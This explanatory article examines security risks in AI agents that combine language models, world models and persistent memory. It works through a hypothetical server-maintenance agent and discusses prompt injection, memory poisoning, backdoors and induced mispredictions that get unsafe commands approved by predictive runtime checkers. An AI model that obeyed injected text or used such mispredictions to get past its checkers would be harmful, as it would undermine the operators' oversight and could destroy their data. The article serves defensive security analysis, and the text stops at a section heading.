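# Cyber risks of AI systems that combine language models, world models and persistent memory

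## What the three components are and how they are combined

In a combined system, a language model, a world model and persistent memory all influence what the system does. The language model reasons over text and selects actions. The world model is a learned model of an environment that predicts how the environment will change if the system takes a given action. Persistent memory holds records that the system writes in one session and reads in later ones. Researchers developed the components largely separately, and each brings weaknesses from its own field. Combining them adds a loop in which a note from an earlier session can affect a prediction, the prediction can determine whether a command runs, and the command's result can become the next note.

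### Language-model agents

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It becomes an agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions over several steps, when the software around it treats part of its output as commands. The model writes a request to open a file or run a program, the software executes the request, and the result returns to the model as new input. This repeats until the model writes a final answer. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on agent memory, defines a session as one user request, a series of actions each followed by an observation, and a final response.

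Such an agent has limited memory, because its input can hold only so much text and a new session begins without the contents of the old one. It also chooses actions without a separate step that predicts their effects. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), a report from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes this second limitation in terms of two functions. A policy takes a state and returns an action, while a world model takes a state and an action and returns the next state. The report argues that research on language-model agents has dealt almost exclusively with the policy.

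### World models

The phrase "world model" means different things to different groups of researchers. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling*, contrast vision researchers, who may judge a world model by how faithful its generated frames look, with researchers in reinforcement learning (training by reward), who ask whether it improves performance on a task. The second reading is more useful for security, because a wrong prediction does most of its harm through a decision that depends on it. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026), in *False Prophets*, a study of attacks on world models in software agents, write the model as a function M:

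predicted next observation = M(past observations, past actions and the proposed action)

For an agent at a computer terminal, the action is a typed command and the observation is the text that appears on the screen. For a robot, they might be an arm movement and a camera image. M can estimate the effect of an action, such as deleting files, without the agent carrying it out.

Calling M repeatedly gives a rollout, a sequence of predicted future states. The software adds the first prediction to the history as if it had happened, adds another action, and asks for the next prediction. Every prediction after the first therefore depends on earlier predictions. If each step had an independent 95 per cent chance of being right, a ten-step rollout would be right at every step only about 60 per cent of the time. Real errors are not independent, and searching for a good plan can make them worse. *Towards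 Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the safety literature, notes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

In many world models, an encoder compresses the history into a latent state, which is an internal description of the present. The model then predicts the next latent state rather than the next screen or image, often together with a reward or a safety cost. This saves computation and lets the model drop irrelevant detail, but what counts as irrelevant depends on the training objective. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in the one fact that determines whether an action is safe. For example, a latent state might keep the fact that a disk has free space but lose the fact that a directory holds the only backup. The loss would be hard to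 notice because a latent state is a list of numbers with no obvious meaning.

Wang and colleagues distinguish three uses of a world model, and they differ in when a bad prediction matters.

- **Planning.** A planner proposes several sequences of actions, the model rolls each one forward, and the planner picks the sequence with the best predicted outcome. The model sits inside the running system, so an error can change the next action.
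- **Training on imagined experience.** A policy practises inside the model's rollouts instead of the real environment. The finished policy may never call the model again, but it can keep whatever biases the imagined experience contained.
- **Evaluation.** The model predicts the outcome of a proposed action, or scores a whole policy, without issuing actions itself. A runtime checker, the component that approves or blocks an action just before execution, can work this way. Its verdict is worth little if the checker shares the blind spots of the system under test.

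### Persistent memory

Yang and colleagues reduce memory to two operations. After each session the system writes, and before the next one it reads:

M_t = U(M_{t-1}, record of session t)

c_t = ρ(M_{t-1}, request)

M_t is the content of the memory after session t (it is unrelated to the world model M), and the memory starts empty. U is the memory software's write operation, which may include extracting facts, merging entries or linking them. The read operation ρ selects material relevant to the new request, and the software places this selection, c_t, beside the user's words in the language model's input.

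Writing to memory and reading from it both involve more than copying. The five memory systems in *MemoryDojo* store linked notes, graphs of entities and relations, a hierarchy of memories, extracted facts, or a mixture of general and episodic records, so each can store the same session quite differently. Reading methods range from a simple similarity search to traversing a graph.

*Can an LLM dream?* (2026) describes a simple version. The agent is Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and its memory is a list of items, each with a one-line summary and some details. Every night for ten simulated days, the model reads the day's transcript, about 130,000 tokens (word fragments) long, and returns edits that add, update or merge items. Every morning it reads the entire list, so ρ returns every item. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, don't change. Everything the agent learns over the ten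 days is therefore in the list, and anyone who can change the list can change what the agent does.

People also use the word "memory" for the knowledge a model's weights hold from training and for the history in its current input, which normally disappears when the session ends. Persistent memory is separate from both. A world model relies on its weights and current input, and can work without persistent memory.

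### A maintenance agent

In a hypothetical example, an agent that looks after a company's servers receives a ticket about a nearly full disk on one machine. The memory system retrieves two notes: old build files caused the last such alarm, and those files are in a certain directory. The language model reads the ticket and the notes, then drafts a command to delete the files.

Before the command runs, the software sends it to the world model along with the terminal history. The model predicts that the terminal output will show no errors, the files deleted and disk usage at 60 per cent. A runtime checker reads this prediction and approves the command, which then runs on the real server. At the end of the session, the memory system records that running this command in this directory clears this alarm.

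In the notation above, the ticket is the request, the two notes are c_t, the deletion is the proposed action, and the new record becomes part of M_t. Every step relies on one old note for the directory name. If an administrator has since moved something important into that directory, the language model has no information that contradicts the note, and the world model will predict the outcome as if the server were like the ones in its training data.

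Cautious administrators also consult notes and rehearse commands. A virtual machine lets them execute a command on a copy of the system, whereas a world model estimates what execution would look like. Imgrund and colleagues describe world-model predictions as less reliable than traditional simulation but much more flexible, because one model can simulate many environments that nobody has built.

### Systems that exist

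Qwen-AgentWorld, released in June 2026, is a world model for software environments. It comes in versions with 35 and 397 billion parameters and simulates seven settings: tool calls, web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web pages and desktop operating systems. The Qwen Team trained it on more than 10 million recorded interactions. Given the history and an action, it generates a predicted observation, such as an error message or the next screen of a shopping app. On the team's own benchmark, which scores predictions from 0 to 100 against what the real environment returned, the larger version averaged 58.7. It scored 68.5 on software engineering and 37.8 on web search, where the right answer depends on changing web content.

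The team used the model in two ways. First, it served as a separate simulator that supplied practice environments for agents. Search agents that trained in deliberately difficult simulated worlds reached 50.3 per cent, against 45.6 per cent for agents that trained with a live search engine. Simulation without such targeted instructions lowered the score on Tool Decathlon, a test of multi-step software tasks, from 32.4 to 31.5. Second, the team built prediction into the agent by teaching a model to predict environments before teaching it to act in them. Neither use requires the world model to approve live actions, though Imgrund and colleagues study what happens if someone uses it that way. The other model in their study is Meta's Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter language model from 2025 that learned from text traces of shell sessions and running programs.

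Robotics has gone further in merging prediction with action. A world-action model uses the same parameters to predict futures and to generate actions. The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences*, which reports on a survey of about a hundred papers, uses the name more broadly to cover two designs. In a cascaded design, one module generates the expected future and another derives motor commands from it. A joint design does both in a single model, so another program cannot inspect the forecast before an action exists.

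*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamZero, a joint design from the chip company NVIDIA. It is built on a 14-billion-parameter video model that takes camera images, the robot's joint positions and a written instruction, and returns future video together with matching movements. After each 1.6-second chunk, the software replaces the predicted frames with real camera images, which stops errors from accumulating. The movements closely follow the predicted video, so false predictions can lead to wrong actions. A smaller, 5-billion-parameter version was prone to such errors and averaged 21 per cent task progress, against 50 per cent for the full model. DreamZero's visual memory covers about the last six seconds.

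NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 is a family of models that handle language, images, video, sound and action in one architecture. One set of parameters is used to reason over text and images and another to generate video, sound and actions, with information passing between them at every layer. *Cosmos 3* (NVIDIA, 2026) gives the example of a home robot clearing a dinner table, which would otherwise need separate models to find the dishes, move the arm and predict the result. The same model can answer questions about a scene, predict how it will change or, after further training, control a robot. Other software would still have to store notes about the household.

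PHILIA is nearly the reverse case, because it has persistent memory but does not depend on a world model. *A Glimpse into Long-term Physical Coexistence with Intelligent Robots* (Astribot Team, 2026) describes how PHILIA connects robots to OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform that keeps its memory in ordinary text files. Some files hold lasting facts and preferences, and dated notes record daily events. In one demonstration, a user mentions that he usually has sandwiches and espresso for breakfast, and PHILIA later retrieves this to guide a robot's task. A gateway sits between the memory and the motors. The robot control policies behind the gateway are interchangeable, so one of them could contain a world model.

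| System | Language | World model | Persistent memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld | Yes | Yes, predicts text | No, current interaction only |
| Code World Model | Yes | Yes, predicts text | No, current interaction only |
| Cosmos 3 | Yes | Yes, joined with action | Not among its operating modes |
| DreamZero | Takes written instructions | Yes, joined with action | No, about six seconds of video |
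| PHILIA | Yes | Not a required part | Yes, text files |

Some research systems connect a world model to persistent memory. *MemoWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the world model's predictions to save storage. It turns each observation into a set of discrete values and stores a value only if a wrong guess would harm later answers enough to justify the space. The world model fills in the rest at recall. Across five benchmarks, this method averaged 42.4 per cent accuracy, 2.6 points above the best competing method, and used less than half the storage of the most compact competitor. Because a retrieved "memory" is partly a prediction, a fault in the world model can corrupt what the system recalls as well as what it predicts. The tests covered only question answering, so they don't show how the method affects a system's actions.

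In *Memento 3* (2026), the agent instead keeps a lasting rulebook about its environment, written in words, and a program that implements the rules. Together they serve as its world model, so a change to the stored rules can change later predictions. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) describes a more general pattern in which an agent can retrieve past experience, simulate a step and check its safety, then add the results to its input before deciding. For example, a web agent about to press a purchase button could check the predicted next page and stop if it shows an unintended charge.

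Agents with persistent memory are in use, and so are robots with predictive models, but there is little public evidence of a complete combined system in routine operation. Such systems seem for now to be mostly research designs. Imgrund and colleagues, in a paper for a November 2026 workshop, wrote that to the best of their knowledge no publicly available agentic system relied on a world model. That description fits software agents better than robots, since DreamZero's published weights already allow a predictive model to control real robots. It may also overlook some software agents. On the Qwen Team's benchmark, OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 scored 58.3, almost the same as the specialised model. A developer could therefore give an agent a serviceable world model by prompting an ordinary language model to predict terminal output, and outsiders might never know.

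### Security terms and outcome levels

Security specialists usually classify harm by which of three goals it violates. Confidentiality means that only those entitled to information receive it, integrity means that nobody alters data or behaviour without authority, and availability means that the system works when people need it. For the maintenance agent, a leaked password would violate confidentiality, a falsified note would violate integrity, and a server stuck in an endless computation would violate availability. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* that robots with world models need further goals. For example, the represented state should match the real one, predicted futures should obey physics, and a dangerous future should never rank above a safe one. Most of these goals apply integrity to things that older software did not contain.

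The attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can feed something into a system or extract something from it. A trust boundary is a point where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. The maintenance agent has an obvious trust boundary where the ticket enters, because a stranger may have written it. Less obvious boundaries occur where an old note enters a new session and where the agent runs a command based on a prediction. Liu and colleagues see the same pattern in robots that chain several models together. Planners in these robots use predicted futures, and controllers treat the commands they receive as feasible.

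Three kinds of attack recur throughout the literature. Prompt injection is text placed in data that a language model reads and then follows as an instruction, such as a sentence hidden in a ticket. Poisoning is the planting of false or malicious content in training data or memory to change later behaviour. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, which makes it hard to find by ordinary testing. These attacks can overlap. In the attack that Yang and colleagues model, the attacker's only action is to plant text in a single tool result. If the memory system stores that text, the injection is also poisoning.

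Experiments also differ in how far they follow an effect. Wang and colleagues separate four outcome levels: model, planning, behaviour and operation. Suppose someone misleads the maintenance agent's world model. At the model level, the predicted screen text is wrong. At the planning level, this error leads the agent to select a harmful command. At the behaviour level, the command runs and files disappear. The operation level covers what happens over the following days or weeks, including whether the service stays up, whether staff notice, and whether the bad result returns through memory. An effect can stop at any of these steps, so a result at one level does not establish an effect at the next. The benchmark scores for Qwen-AgentWorld are model-level evidence, while DreamZero's task progress on real robots is evidence about behaviour. PHILIA comes closest to the operational setting, but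 it mainly measures whether the language model routes requests to the right robot function, on a test set of 483 utterances, and the evidence for its use of memory comes from demonstrations.

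## How the line between software, decision and action blurs

When an ordinary cleanup script deletes the wrong directory, an administrator can usually say what kind of fault caused it. The script had a bug, a configuration file held a bad value, or somebody ran the script without permission. With the maintenance agent, these explanations run together. A wrong directory name in an old note can end up in the command that the language model writes, in the outcome that the world model predicts and in the deletion itself. The case for treating this as a distinct security problem rests on four premises:

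1. Conventional security separates code from data and authorises actions at a known point.
2. A language model reads data and instructions through one channel.
3. When a plan depends on a world model, a prediction helps decide what the system does.
4. Persistent memory lets today's input shape tomorrow's behaviour.

If all four premises hold, one change to data can act as a change to the program, the decision and the action at once. The premises are broadly true, but older systems had already crossed the lines these premises describe, and the conclusion depends heavily on how a developer connects the parts.

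### Code, data and permission

Many of the principles behind conventional security date from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which describes how a computer should control access to shared information. To authorise a principal, the person or other entity accountable for an activity, is to grant it access to certain information. In the paper's airline example, a reservation agent may book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, while a boarding agent may also print the passenger lists for his own flights. The principle of fail-safe defaults is to refuse access unless a rule grants it, and the principle of complete mediation is to check authority on every access to every object. The paper also describes protected subsystems, whose data only their own programs can touch. Outside programs can enter a subsystem only at specified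 points, which are the "known point" of the first premise.

Hardware and operating systems help separate code from data by marking some regions of memory as executable and preventing anything stored elsewhere from running. *The Good, the Bad, and the Weird* (2018), an article from the security company Trail of Bits, compares memory maps from 1995, 2003, 2008 and 2016 in which the executable area shrinks as protections tighten.

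The premise overstates how well the boundary holds in real systems. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that many of the most widely used commercial systems of their day had no defence against a determined user. Attackers have also made data behave like code for decades. *Exploit Programming* (Bratus, Locasto and colleagues, 2011) describes "weird machines", unplanned forms of computation inside a program that an attacker can drive with crafted input. Researchers at Dartmouth treat an exploit as a program whose success proves that the target contains such a machine. But engineers regard a weird machine as a fault in a boundary the designer intended, and a repair can restore that boundary. The argument about combined systems depends only on the weaker premise that the boundary exists by design, even if it often fails in practice.

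### One channel for data and instructions

The fix for SQL injection is an example of such a repair. SQL is a language for querying databases, and a poorly written website may build a query by pasting a visitor's input into it. If the visitor types fragments of SQL, the database engine runs them, which can expose or alter the whole database. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, groups this attack with cross-site scripting, which plants code in web pages, and buffer overflows, which exploit errors in handling memory. In each case a system executes data as an instruction. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the structure of the query separately from the visitor's values, so the engine cannot treat a value as a command. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare.

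A language model has no mechanism that reliably separates instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of them. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score a CV containing hidden text that tells the model to approve the candidate. Developers can make such attacks, known as prompt injection, harder by training models to prioritise the real instructions or by marking which passages are data, but neither method guarantees separation. David C argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a reference to the term "confused deputy", which means a privileged component that uses its authority for someone who lacks it.

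That judgement concerns current language models, and a different architecture might change it. But better parsing would not settle whether a sentence is data or an instruction, because that depends on who wrote it and what the owner of the server wanted. A customer's surname should never act as a database command, but a ticket that asks the maintenance agent to restart a service after clearing the disk may contain the instruction the agent should follow. The second premise therefore holds despite older precedents such as SQL injection, in which data was also treated as instructions, because database engineers could specify which was which.

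### Predictions that help decide

Even without a world model, an agent acts on predictions of a sort. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that connecting a text predictor to software that executes its output "turns prediction into control". A world model also predicts the consequences of an action. In the threat model that Imgrund and colleagues use, an attacker shapes the input to an agent, the agent simulates its proposed action, and the simulated result helps determine whether the real action goes ahead. Such a check relies on an estimate of what will happen if, for example, a file is deleted, whereas a conventional permission check relies on a list of who may delete the file, which an administrator can look up.

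Many errors in such an estimate are harmless. Wang and colleagues propose a way to pick out the ones that matter. Take the internal state z_t and a set of candidate plans A_t. Let G(M, z_t, A_t) list the safety-relevant relations that follow from world model M, such as which plans are feasible and which one looks safest. Replacing M with an altered model M′ produces a decision-critical error if

G(M, z_t, A_t) ≠ G(M′, z_t, A_t)

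If the maintenance agent predicted 61 per cent disk usage instead of 60, every entry in G would probably stay the same. But wrongly predicting that no running program needs the directory could move its deletion from the unsafe plans to the safe ones. The effect of an error depends on which plans the system considers and how it chooses among them, so the same error can be critical in one system and irrelevant in another.

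Industrial control software has long made decisions and acted on them. In model predictive control, which oil refineries have used for decades, a controller predicts how the plant will respond to several possible sequences of settings, applies the first step of the best one, then measures the plant and repeats the calculation. The runtime safety methods that Liu and colleagues catalogue include filters from 2017 and 2018 for robots and other control systems without language models. One of these filters can fail if its estimate of the current state is wrong, and another if its model of the system's dynamics is wrong. A world model can be misled in the same two ways.

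The refinery controller and the maintenance agent differ mainly in how well engineers can state the limits of their models. Wang and colleagues observe that a simulator built from physics may carry explicit assumptions about where it is valid, while a learned simulator carries assumptions about its training data and how well it generalises. An engineer can state the temperature range over which a reactor model is valid, but would find it much harder to state the range of shell commands for which a learned model of a terminal is valid. The refinery controller also chooses among valve settings, whereas the maintenance agent can write almost any command.

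*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) traces the gradual blurring of software, decision and action through robotics. In the 1980s and 1990s, robots mostly followed predefined logic, with separate modules for perception, decision and movement. Engineers then added learning to individual modules but kept control of the overall structure. From the 2010s, learned policies began to map sensor readings directly to actions, and language models have since taken over some of the planning.

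### Memory across sessions

When an agent retrieves an old record, the text enters the same channel as the agent's instructions. The agent can then treat a sentence that a stranger wrote last month as a standing instruction. Chu and colleagues note that some systems revise their world model when its predictions fail. Stored experience may therefore change later predictions as well as later commands.

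Stored cross-site scripting is the closest precedent. An attacker posts a comment that contains code, the website saves it, and every later visitor's browser runs it. The code can run days after it was posted, with the visitor's privileges and without the attacker present. Websites prevent this by converting the characters that mark the start of code, so that the browser displays the comment as text.

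That defence relies on the browser having a grammar for code. A sentence such as "old build files are in this directory" contains nothing to convert, and it is dangerous only if it is false or out of date. Memory poisoning resembles two older problems. It can deliver an instruction, as stored cross-site scripting does, or a false fact, as a forged database record does, and the same natural-language note can do both.

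Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that to find out whether a user called O'Hara can read a file, one must also ask whether he can change the file's access rules, and then whether he can change who may change them. Controlling who can influence an agent's memory involves a similar chain of questions, with fewer clear answers. A person who cannot edit a note may still be able to write a ticket, and the ticket may influence the session from which the agent writes the note.

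### From the premises to the conclusion

Suppose a misleading ticket causes the maintenance agent to store the wrong directory name in its memory, and a week later the agent deletes that directory with the runtime checker's approval. That one false record supplied part of a program, influenced a decision and led to an action.

Put that way, the conclusion is true but unremarkable, because data has always influenced decisions, including many automatic ones. For example, a false balance in a bank's database can lead an ordinary program to approve a loan and pay out money.

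A stronger version of the claim is that data can affect a wider range of actions in an agent than in conventional software. The bank's developers decided in advance what the program does with a balance. A false balance might release a payment, but it can't make the program email the customer list to a stranger. Text in an agent's memory can potentially lead the agent to take any action it has permission to take. David C reaches the same conclusion about prompt injection when he says that designers should assume an attacker will do the worst that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. This stronger version is the one worth defending, but it is true only to the extent that the surrounding software doesn't restrict which actions the agent can choose.

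The phrase "at once" also leaves out several points where the effect might stop. The language model might treat the note as unreliable, the world model might predict the loss of a backup, or a fixed rule might forbid deletions in that directory. The premises show that a single false record can get past all of these checks, but not how often it does. They do suggest that trouble is more likely where checks rely on the same record, because such checks tend to fail together. If the world model also receives the false note, its agreement with the language model is weak evidence that the command is safe.

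### Modular and merged designs

The best objection to the argument is that developers can keep the functions separate. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes a design in which a learned model emits text and conventional software turns the text into effects. It calls this "Cartesian agency", after Descartes' division of mind and body. The software controls permissions, stopping rules, retries and the format of memory. Developers can log each request, restrict the available tools and run commands in a sandbox (an isolated environment). A language model that obeys a malicious ticket can still only output a deletion request, which the software can reject. Authorisation can therefore stay at a known point after a language model is added.

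Such a gate can enforce a rule about which directories the agent may touch, but it cannot distinguish a command to clear the wrong directory from a command to clear the right one if the agent has legitimate access to both. The boundary may also weaken because, according to a prediction in the same article, training on long sequences of tool use will move decisions about when to stop, which tool to choose and what to remember out of the software and into the model. More integrated agents may cope better with disturbances, but other software has fewer points at which to intervene in them.

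World-action models, which join prediction and movement, blur this line the most. A supervisor who approves the predicted video has not necessarily approved the motor command. Liu and colleagues warn that the two can differ, citing an attack called BadWAM. Wang and colleagues also associate models that share representations and data between prediction and action with the risk of common-mode failure, in which one fault disables both a component and the check on it.

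Even so, Wang and colleagues argue that people diagnosing a failure should keep separating the functions, including when one network performs several of them. They distinguish six functions: collecting data, estimating the current state, predicting possible futures, comparing them, acting, and learning from the result. If a robot drives into a glass door, for example, it may never have represented the door, or it may have represented the door but predicted that it would stop in time. It may also have predicted the collision but penalized it too little, or chosen a safe path that its wheels failed to follow. Better cameras could help with the first fault but would do little for the others, so describing the whole network as "the policy" would make the right repair harder to find.

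This argument is persuasive about explanation but less useful for protection. Naming a function inside a network does not create a place to put a check. An engineer would have to probe or alter a joint model's internal states to find out whether it had represented the door, and there may still be no point at which a separate program could block the movement. A developer who wants to be able to block it that way has to build the separation into the system.

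### Seven properties to protect

If the old boundaries between software, decision and action are no longer enough to describe what has gone wrong, a security team needs other terms. Liu and colleagues propose further security goals for robots with world models, which amount to seven properties. Most of them also apply to software, as these examples for the maintenance agent show.

| Property | Requirement | A possible violation |
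|---|---|---|
| State integrity | The represented world matches the real one | The agent's picture of the server omits the backups in a directory |
| Dynamics fidelity | Predicted futures obey physical, temporal and causal constraints | The model predicts that an hour-long job will finish in a second |
| Affordance correctness | The model identifies which actions are feasible and safe for each object | It treats a live database file as disposable |
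| Constraint compliance | Predicted and executed sequences obey safety and task rules | The plan deletes logs that the company must keep |
| Trajectory-ranking integrity | Dangerous futures do not rank above safe alternatives | Wiping a disk scores higher than moving files to a spare one |
| Uncertainty calibration | The model is not confidently wrong in unfamiliar or hostile conditions | It is nearly certain about software released after its training |
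| Feedback provenance | Memories, logs and tool outputs remain attributable and trustworthy | A note records a success but not the ticket behind it |

Several of these would be familiar to control engineers, who have always needed accurate state estimates and controllers that stay within their limits. Feedback provenance also has a precedent in ADEPT, a system described by Saltzer and Schroeder that gave every output file the highest security classification found among its inputs. A memory system could similarly give each summary the trust level of its least trusted source.

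Dynamics fidelity and uncertainty calibration fit less neatly into the older scheme. Integrity traditionally means that nobody has made an unauthorised change, but a world model can lack either property even when its weights are exactly as the developer shipped them. An attacker can exploit a situation that the model already predicts badly without altering anything, so digital signatures and access lists would not detect the problem.

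### Four tests of newness

People can give a familiar attack a new name just because its target contains a neural network. Four tests help to identify a new kind of risk: whether the attack threatens something that earlier systems didn't contain, enters by a new route, persists in a new way, or defeats defences that used to work. The last test matters most in practice because it shows whether existing security work is enough.

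Memory poisoning does poorly on the first two tests. Organisations have long protected stored records, and stored cross-site scripting already let strangers plant harmful content through an ordinary web form. Poisoned memory persists somewhat differently, because a memory system may summarise a false note, merge it with others and use it in later sessions. Deleting the original might therefore leave its consequences in place. Conventional data processing can also spread an error through derived records, but usually by fixed rules that an engineer can retrace. The clearest difference is that defences such as converting special characters or using parameterised queries have no effect on a plausible sentence in a note. Restrictions on what the agent may do still work, since they don't depend on recognising the sentence as malicious.

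Sensor spoofing, which feeds false signals to a camera, satellite receiver or other sensor, is mostly an old attack whose effects now extend further. Liu and colleagues describe its effect on a world model as a false starting state. The model's predicted futures may all be consistent with one another and still start from a situation that does not exist. Conventional controllers also depend on their estimate of the present, and the filters that track an aircraft's position can carry one bad reading into later estimates. Comparing several sensors, or checking readings against physical laws, remains a sensible defence. Robots that understand language do give attackers one new route, because a language model may read the words on a printed notice and treat them as an instruction, whereas an older vision system would only detect the notice as an object.

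An induced misprediction occurs when an attacker causes the world model to predict the wrong outcome, for example by supplying a script whose behaviour depends on information unavailable to the model. Some existing malware similarly stays inactive until an antivirus program has finished monitoring it in a simulated computer. The attack has no lasting effect of its own, though memory may preserve the result. It also exposes more data to theft because, as Imgrund and colleagues point out, the world model's input can retain a secret that has since disappeared from the real server.

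Induced misprediction gives a mixed result on the fourth test. A filter that looks for hidden instructions may find none, because the script only has to behave differently from what the model predicts. Running the script in an isolated copy of the server, a defence that predates world models, would reveal many of these differences. This defence fails only if the developer has replaced the isolated copy with a prediction, or if nobody can make a faithful copy, as with a busy street or someone else's website. Part of the novelty therefore comes from developers choosing to give up an older safeguard for speed or flexibility.

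### Changed meanings or a separate problem

Liu and colleagues argue that familiar attacks such as poisoning, backdoors and prompt injection "take on distinct meanings" when they corrupt world states, learned dynamics or safety costs. If they are right, a security team can keep its existing catalogue of attacks, but it also has to trace how each one affects the system's predictions and then its actions. The results for sensor spoofing fit this description well.

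Imgrund and colleagues argue that the security of world models "cannot be reduced to mere LLM robustness", meaning how well the underlying language model resists manipulation. They identify seven causes of misprediction. Three come from language models and might become less of a problem as those models improve: producing very long outputs, misleading patterns in code and prompt injection. The other four are hard for any learned simulator to remove. Some programs have running times that nobody can determine without running them, some behave randomly, and others depend on system details the model was never given or on outside devices or networks that keep changing. In their tests, the models mostly resisted prompt injection but failed badly elsewhere, which supports the distinction.

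This shows that the two problems are different, but not that world models bring a wholly new one. A language model that no attacker could manipulate would still lack information about a particular server's network connections. So would a human expert without access to the server, and conventional tools for analysing programs also face limits on predicting running time. The two positions are compatible because Liu and colleagues mainly describe how attacks get in and what they corrupt, while Imgrund and colleagues explain why a prediction can be wrong even when nobody has corrupted the model.

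Broader claims that world models differ from classical software need more care. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) lists three differences: world models generate futures in which errors compound, encode information in a form that people can't easily interpret, and feed controllers that act on the results. It adds that two widely used threat catalogues, from OWASP and MITRE, do not explicitly cover the planning loop. The difficulty of interpreting world models does make auditing harder, but compounding error also occurs in numerical simulation, and it varies between designs. In Parmar's experiment, the effect of a disturbance one step later was 2.26 times as large in one recurrent world model as in a comparison without memory, but 0.65 times as large in a variant with random components.

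Similarly, Ma and colleagues argue that some robot failures can't be reduced to either language model flaws or conventional control faults, because a plan can be correct in language and still be physically dangerous. For example, the instruction "clear the table" doesn't specify how hard to grip a glass. Ma and colleagues also contrast physical systems, where the same action can have different results in different states, with digital ones, where the same input produces the same output. This contrast is too sharp, because software agents share at least some of the problem whenever they act on a system whose state they know only in part. The maintenance agent's command could remove old build files on one server and the only backup on another.

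## Predictions used as permission to act

The maintenance agent's deletion went ahead because the predicted result looked harmless. When a system uses a prediction as permission to act, an error in the prediction can allow a harmful command to run.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, describe a runtime checker of this kind for agents that operate a computer. For each action a that the agent proposes, a language model acting as the world model describes the next screen and the likely long-term consequences, then lists the safety rules that the action would break. A fixed formula converts the list into a risk score r(a), and the agent may carry out the action only if

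r(a) ≤ τ

where τ is a threshold that the developer chooses. If every candidate scores above the threshold, the agent gets an explanation of the risk and has to propose something else.

There is a good case for such checkers. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that changes a computer's system-wide version of Python, a programming language, to get one project running. The project works, but other services that depend on the old version break, and the repair may mean reinstalling the system. A filter that checks only the current state and the proposed command would probably allow the change. Chen and colleagues report that their predictive checker achieved safety scores above 97.6 per cent on two benchmarks, and that task performance on one of them was up to 21.4 per cent better than with checkers that don't predict.

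### What makes a permit false

A false permit is an unsafe action that a runtime checker approves because it predicts a safe result. Let y(a) be 1 if action a is unsafe in the real environment and 0 if it is not. The checker issues a false permit when

r(a) ≤ τ and y(a) = 1

In an ordinary wrong prediction, the predicted observation differs from the real one, but the permit based on it may still be sound. A false permit can also follow from a correct prediction. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (Hu, Cristea and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is about to install a software update from an unverified source. A world model may correctly predict that the update will install successfully but leave out that the source is unverified, which should have stopped the installation.

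Liu and colleagues use the term "predictive safety illusion" for the false assurance that follows. An approval looks like evidence that someone has checked the action. If an administrator stops reading commands because the checker has approved them, the system could be less safe than it was without a checker.

### How an attacker could use a misprediction

Imgrund and colleagues study this risk in agents that work at a computer terminal. In their threat model, the attacker controls part of what the agent reads but does not alter the world model's weights. They leave open how the attacker gets a command in front of the agent, which could happen through prompt injection or a legitimate interface.

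An attacker may want to violate integrity by hiding a harmful step inside ordinary instructions, so that the predicted result leaves it out. To attack availability, they would instead get the checker to approve a job that never ends. Secrets retained in the world model's input could compromise confidentiality.

The main example of a misprediction involves no attacker. A deployment script is meant to delete old build files from a folder inside a project. It finds the project through an environment variable, a named setting that the operating system passes to programs. GitHub's automated build service normally sets this variable, and the world model predicts that only the old build files will be deleted, as if the script were running there. On the agent's machine, the variable is not set. The shell (the program that interprets commands) replaces an unset variable with nothing, so the path starts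 at the top of the disk instead of at the project folder. The command then deletes the contents of a system folder that holds essential programs.

The prediction would have been right on many machines. The terminal prompt for *Qwen-AgentWorld* has a place for a snapshot of the machine, and a developer can add details such as free disk space. A snapshot that listed the environment variables might have prevented this error. But nobody can list every relevant detail of a live server, and the model tends to fill the gaps with typical details.

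### Seven causes of misprediction

Imgrund and colleagues regard four of their seven causes as fundamental: running time, non-determinism, missing knowledge and the external environment. They tested a script for each.

The script that tests predictions of running time computes a value of the Ackermann function, which takes an enormous number of steps even for small inputs. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted that the script would return the correct answer, 65,533, within the 30 seconds allowed, but the real script was still running after an hour. The model may have predicted the right value because it appears in its training data. Code World Model also failed to predict the delay, and it gave the wrong answer, 5.

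A non-deterministic program can produce different results on different runs. In one script, three concurrent processes each write a letter, and the operating system's scheduling decides the order. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted that the letters would be written in the order they appear in the script, but the real run produced a different order. An attacker could write a script that is harmless in the order the model tends to predict and harmful in another.

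In the example of missing knowledge, both models had learned a new option in a standard tool for measuring disk usage and predicted that it would work. The test machine ran an older release without the option, so the command failed. More recent training data would not have helped, because the models lacked information about this machine. They made a similar error about the external environment when a script checked the state of a network connection. Both predicted that the connection was up, but the machine had no connection of that name.

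Better training might reduce the other three causes. Models lose count in very long outputs. They can also follow a familiar pattern instead of the actual code. For example, Code World Model predicted a normal result for a search routine with one reversed step, while Qwen-AgentWorld correctly predicted that the mistake would make it run forever. Prompt injection can work through code comments, which have no effect on the real program. Code World Model followed an instruction in a comment to print "error", but Qwen-AgentWorld gave the correct result.

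### The halting problem

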